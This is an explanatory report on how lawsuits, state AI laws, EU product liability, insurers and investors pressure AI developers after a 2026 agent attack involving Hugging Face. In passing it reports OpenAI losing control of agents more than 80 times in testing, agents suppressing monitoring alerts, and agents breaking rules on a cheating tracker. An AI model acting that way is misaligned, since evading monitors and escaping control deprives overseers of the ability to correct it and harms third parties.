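Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. California also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company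 also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### How much could OpenAI have to pay?

The maximum penalty for each violation is small: $2,500 per defendant in California, $5,000 in Idaho, $40,000 in Iowa and $50,000 under one Nebraska law. The total depends mostly on what a court counts as a violation. California is suing two OpenAI entities, so each violation could cost them a combined $5,000. If a court counted 80 losses of control, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every four minutes at its current revenue of $50 billion a year. If the court instead counted misleading statements to ten million customers, the maximum would be $50 billion.

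The best precedent is a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for claiming that its platforms were safe for children, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million in relief. The total of $942 million is about $440 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents. The eight states suing OpenAI have about 24 million residents, so at the same rate OpenAI would pay more than $10 billion, about a fifth of its annual revenue. This estimate is very rough because the states' laws, the products and the evidence all differ.

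A company deciding on a launch would discount that sum. If it expected to pay $10 billion in three years and discounted at 20% a year, the cost today would be $5.8 billion. If it also put its chance of losing at one in three, the expected cost would be $1.9 billion, about two weeks of OpenAI's revenue. That would still justify some extra testing if the testing substantially reduced the chance of losing.

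Lawsuits usually come too late to change the launch they concern. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes about a dozen private suits, most of which claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing in May 2024 to beat Google. By the time eight states sued OpenAI, it had retired that model. Many states sued Meta in 2023, and it didn't settle until August 2026, for up to $18 billion.

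Investigations can move faster. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and by August 3 Iowa was leading 15 states that demanded answers (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California announced an investigation in September, the same month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The pressure may have contributed to the cancellation, though OpenAI cited the model's test results.

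Some suits also name the person who makes the final decision. Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, named Altman as a defendant in June 2026, and Texas did the same in October. An executive who might have to pay personally has a reason to be cautious even if the company could easily afford the penalty.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Florida's suit goes further than the consumer protection cases. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability among the suit's legal theories. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful, whereas a negligence claim requires the victim to show that the maker took less care than a reasonable company would have. A developer that ran all the usual tests might therefore escape a negligence claim over a rare failure but lose under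 strict liability.

Strict liability normally applies to products, and US courts have often declined to treat software and words as products. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the case for an undisclosed amount. The ruling was preliminary and other courts need not follow it, so whether such apps count as products remains unsettled in the United States.

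The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI that people use over the internet. A maker can be liable, even if it was not at fault, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It remains responsible for defects introduced by updates it controls. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect exists when the victim shows that it is likely.

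These rules suit chatbots well, because victims can't inspect a model's weights and its maker can change it after the sale. But they don't cover purely financial losses, such as a payment an agent sends to the wrong person. Makers may also have a defence if nobody could have found the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company that had measured a failure at one in 100,000 conversations would struggle to use this defence, while one that hadn't looked would still have to show that the failure was impossible to find.

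### What the new AI laws require

Legislators can also impose duties before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers to managers or public authorities. It doesn't list reports to private evaluators such as METR, which is where the OpenAI researchers' dispute arose.

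New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires safety frameworks from developers above $500 million in revenue but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

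California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes, so the fines alone give it little reason to delay a launch. Even for a company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

The duty to publish may matter more than the fine, because it gives customers, investors and prosecutors evidence they would otherwise lack. It is also timely, because the report on a new model is due by release. The Illinois audits are annual, which is less frequent than launches. OpenAI released three major models between July and November 2026, so an audit might not have covered any of them until they were already in use. It could still find weaknesses in how the company approves releases.

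The laws also leave out most everyday harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so a chatbot that flatters millions of users doesn't qualify. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not qualify under that heading.

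Federal regulators have broader powers over ordinary consumer harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In October 2026 it confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order, then seeks more than $50,000 for each breach, so it has more power over a company's later launches than over its first.

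### Do customers and investors punish failures?

The Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to have driven many people away from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's weekly user count rose by about a fifth between July and September, then stayed about the same until December, after the lawsuits. Rivals had also released strong products, so there is no way to tell whether safety concerns slowed its growth. The attack hurt other organisations, so most users had little reason to leave.

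Businesses have more at stake. Suppose a company can choose between two agents. The more capable one would save it $3 million a year but carries a 2% annual chance of a breach costing $100 million, so its expected benefit is $1 million a year. The weaker one would save $2 million a year with a 0.2% annual chance of the same breach, so its expected benefit is $1.8 million. The company should choose the weaker agent, even if its managers don't mind risk. A vendor could win the contract by making its product more secure or by selling a version with fewer permissions.

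But the business has to know those breach rates, and vendors' tests don't predict real breaches well. Public comparisons such as Gray Swan's cheating tracker help a little, because buyers can at least see when one agent breaks rules much more often than another under the same conditions.

Insurers could base premiums on such differences, but some have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. An exclusion encourages caution by making a business bear its own losses, but it offers no discount for choosing a safer agent. Premiums based on test results would reward businesses for buying safer agents and vendors for making them.

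Investors may influence OpenAI more than fines do. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI's treatment of users, days after the company filed confidentially to go public (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so if legal trouble lowered its valuation by 1%, it would cost shareholders $8.5 billion, far more than the maximum fine under any of the state AI laws. But investors also want growth, and delaying a product could lower the valuation too.

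### What Character.AI's bankruptcy shows

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had once valued it at over $1 billion, and it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). These facts do not by themselves show that the market or the courts punished the company for being unsafe.

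Other causes are at least as plausible. Its founders left for Google in 2024 along with some of the research staff. In late 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and lost some of its most devoted users as a result. General-purpose chatbots had also become better at playing characters. The lawsuits added legal costs and probably prompted the restrictions on minors, but separating their effect from that of the other causes would require the company's accounts.

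The bankruptcy also shows that victims can recover only what a company has. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and the service will keep running. If victims had claims of $500 million and received the whole price, they would get about six cents on the dollar. They would probably get less, because secured lenders are usually paid first. Liability therefore deters a start-up with few assets much less than it deters OpenAI, unless the law also requires the start-up to carry insurance.

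### Could outside pressure backfire?

Critics often object that rules favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. The $500 million thresholds in California and New York address much of this concern, since a new company can grow considerably before the main duties apply. The EU directive has no such threshold, so even a small firm could face a claim large enough to ruin it.

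Rules may also reward paperwork, since a company can publish a thorough framework and still test badly. Frequent formal assessments can take time from better work, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. Independent audits would help if auditors examined test records and repeated some of the tests. But developers that chose their own auditors would have a reason to pick lenient ones, as sellers did under the Common Criteria.

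Fear of liability could discourage companies from looking for problems or disclosing them. The states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and California's cites the company's report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A rival that published nothing would have given prosecutors less to quote. But California is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly withheld, so staying silent is also risky. Mandatory reporting reduces the disadvantage of disclosing problems because every large developer has to report them. US law goes further for aviation by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. A similar rule for AI incident reports would encourage candour, as long as victims could still obtain the underlying facts.

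Consumer protection law creates a different problem, because a company can avoid misleading people by promising less instead of making its product safer. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that Florida's complaint opens with OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so." A cautious lawyer might just delete the phrase. Laws that require a developer to publish its safety plans make it harder to promise less, and strict liability makes doing so largely useless, since the company would pay for a defect whatever it had promised.
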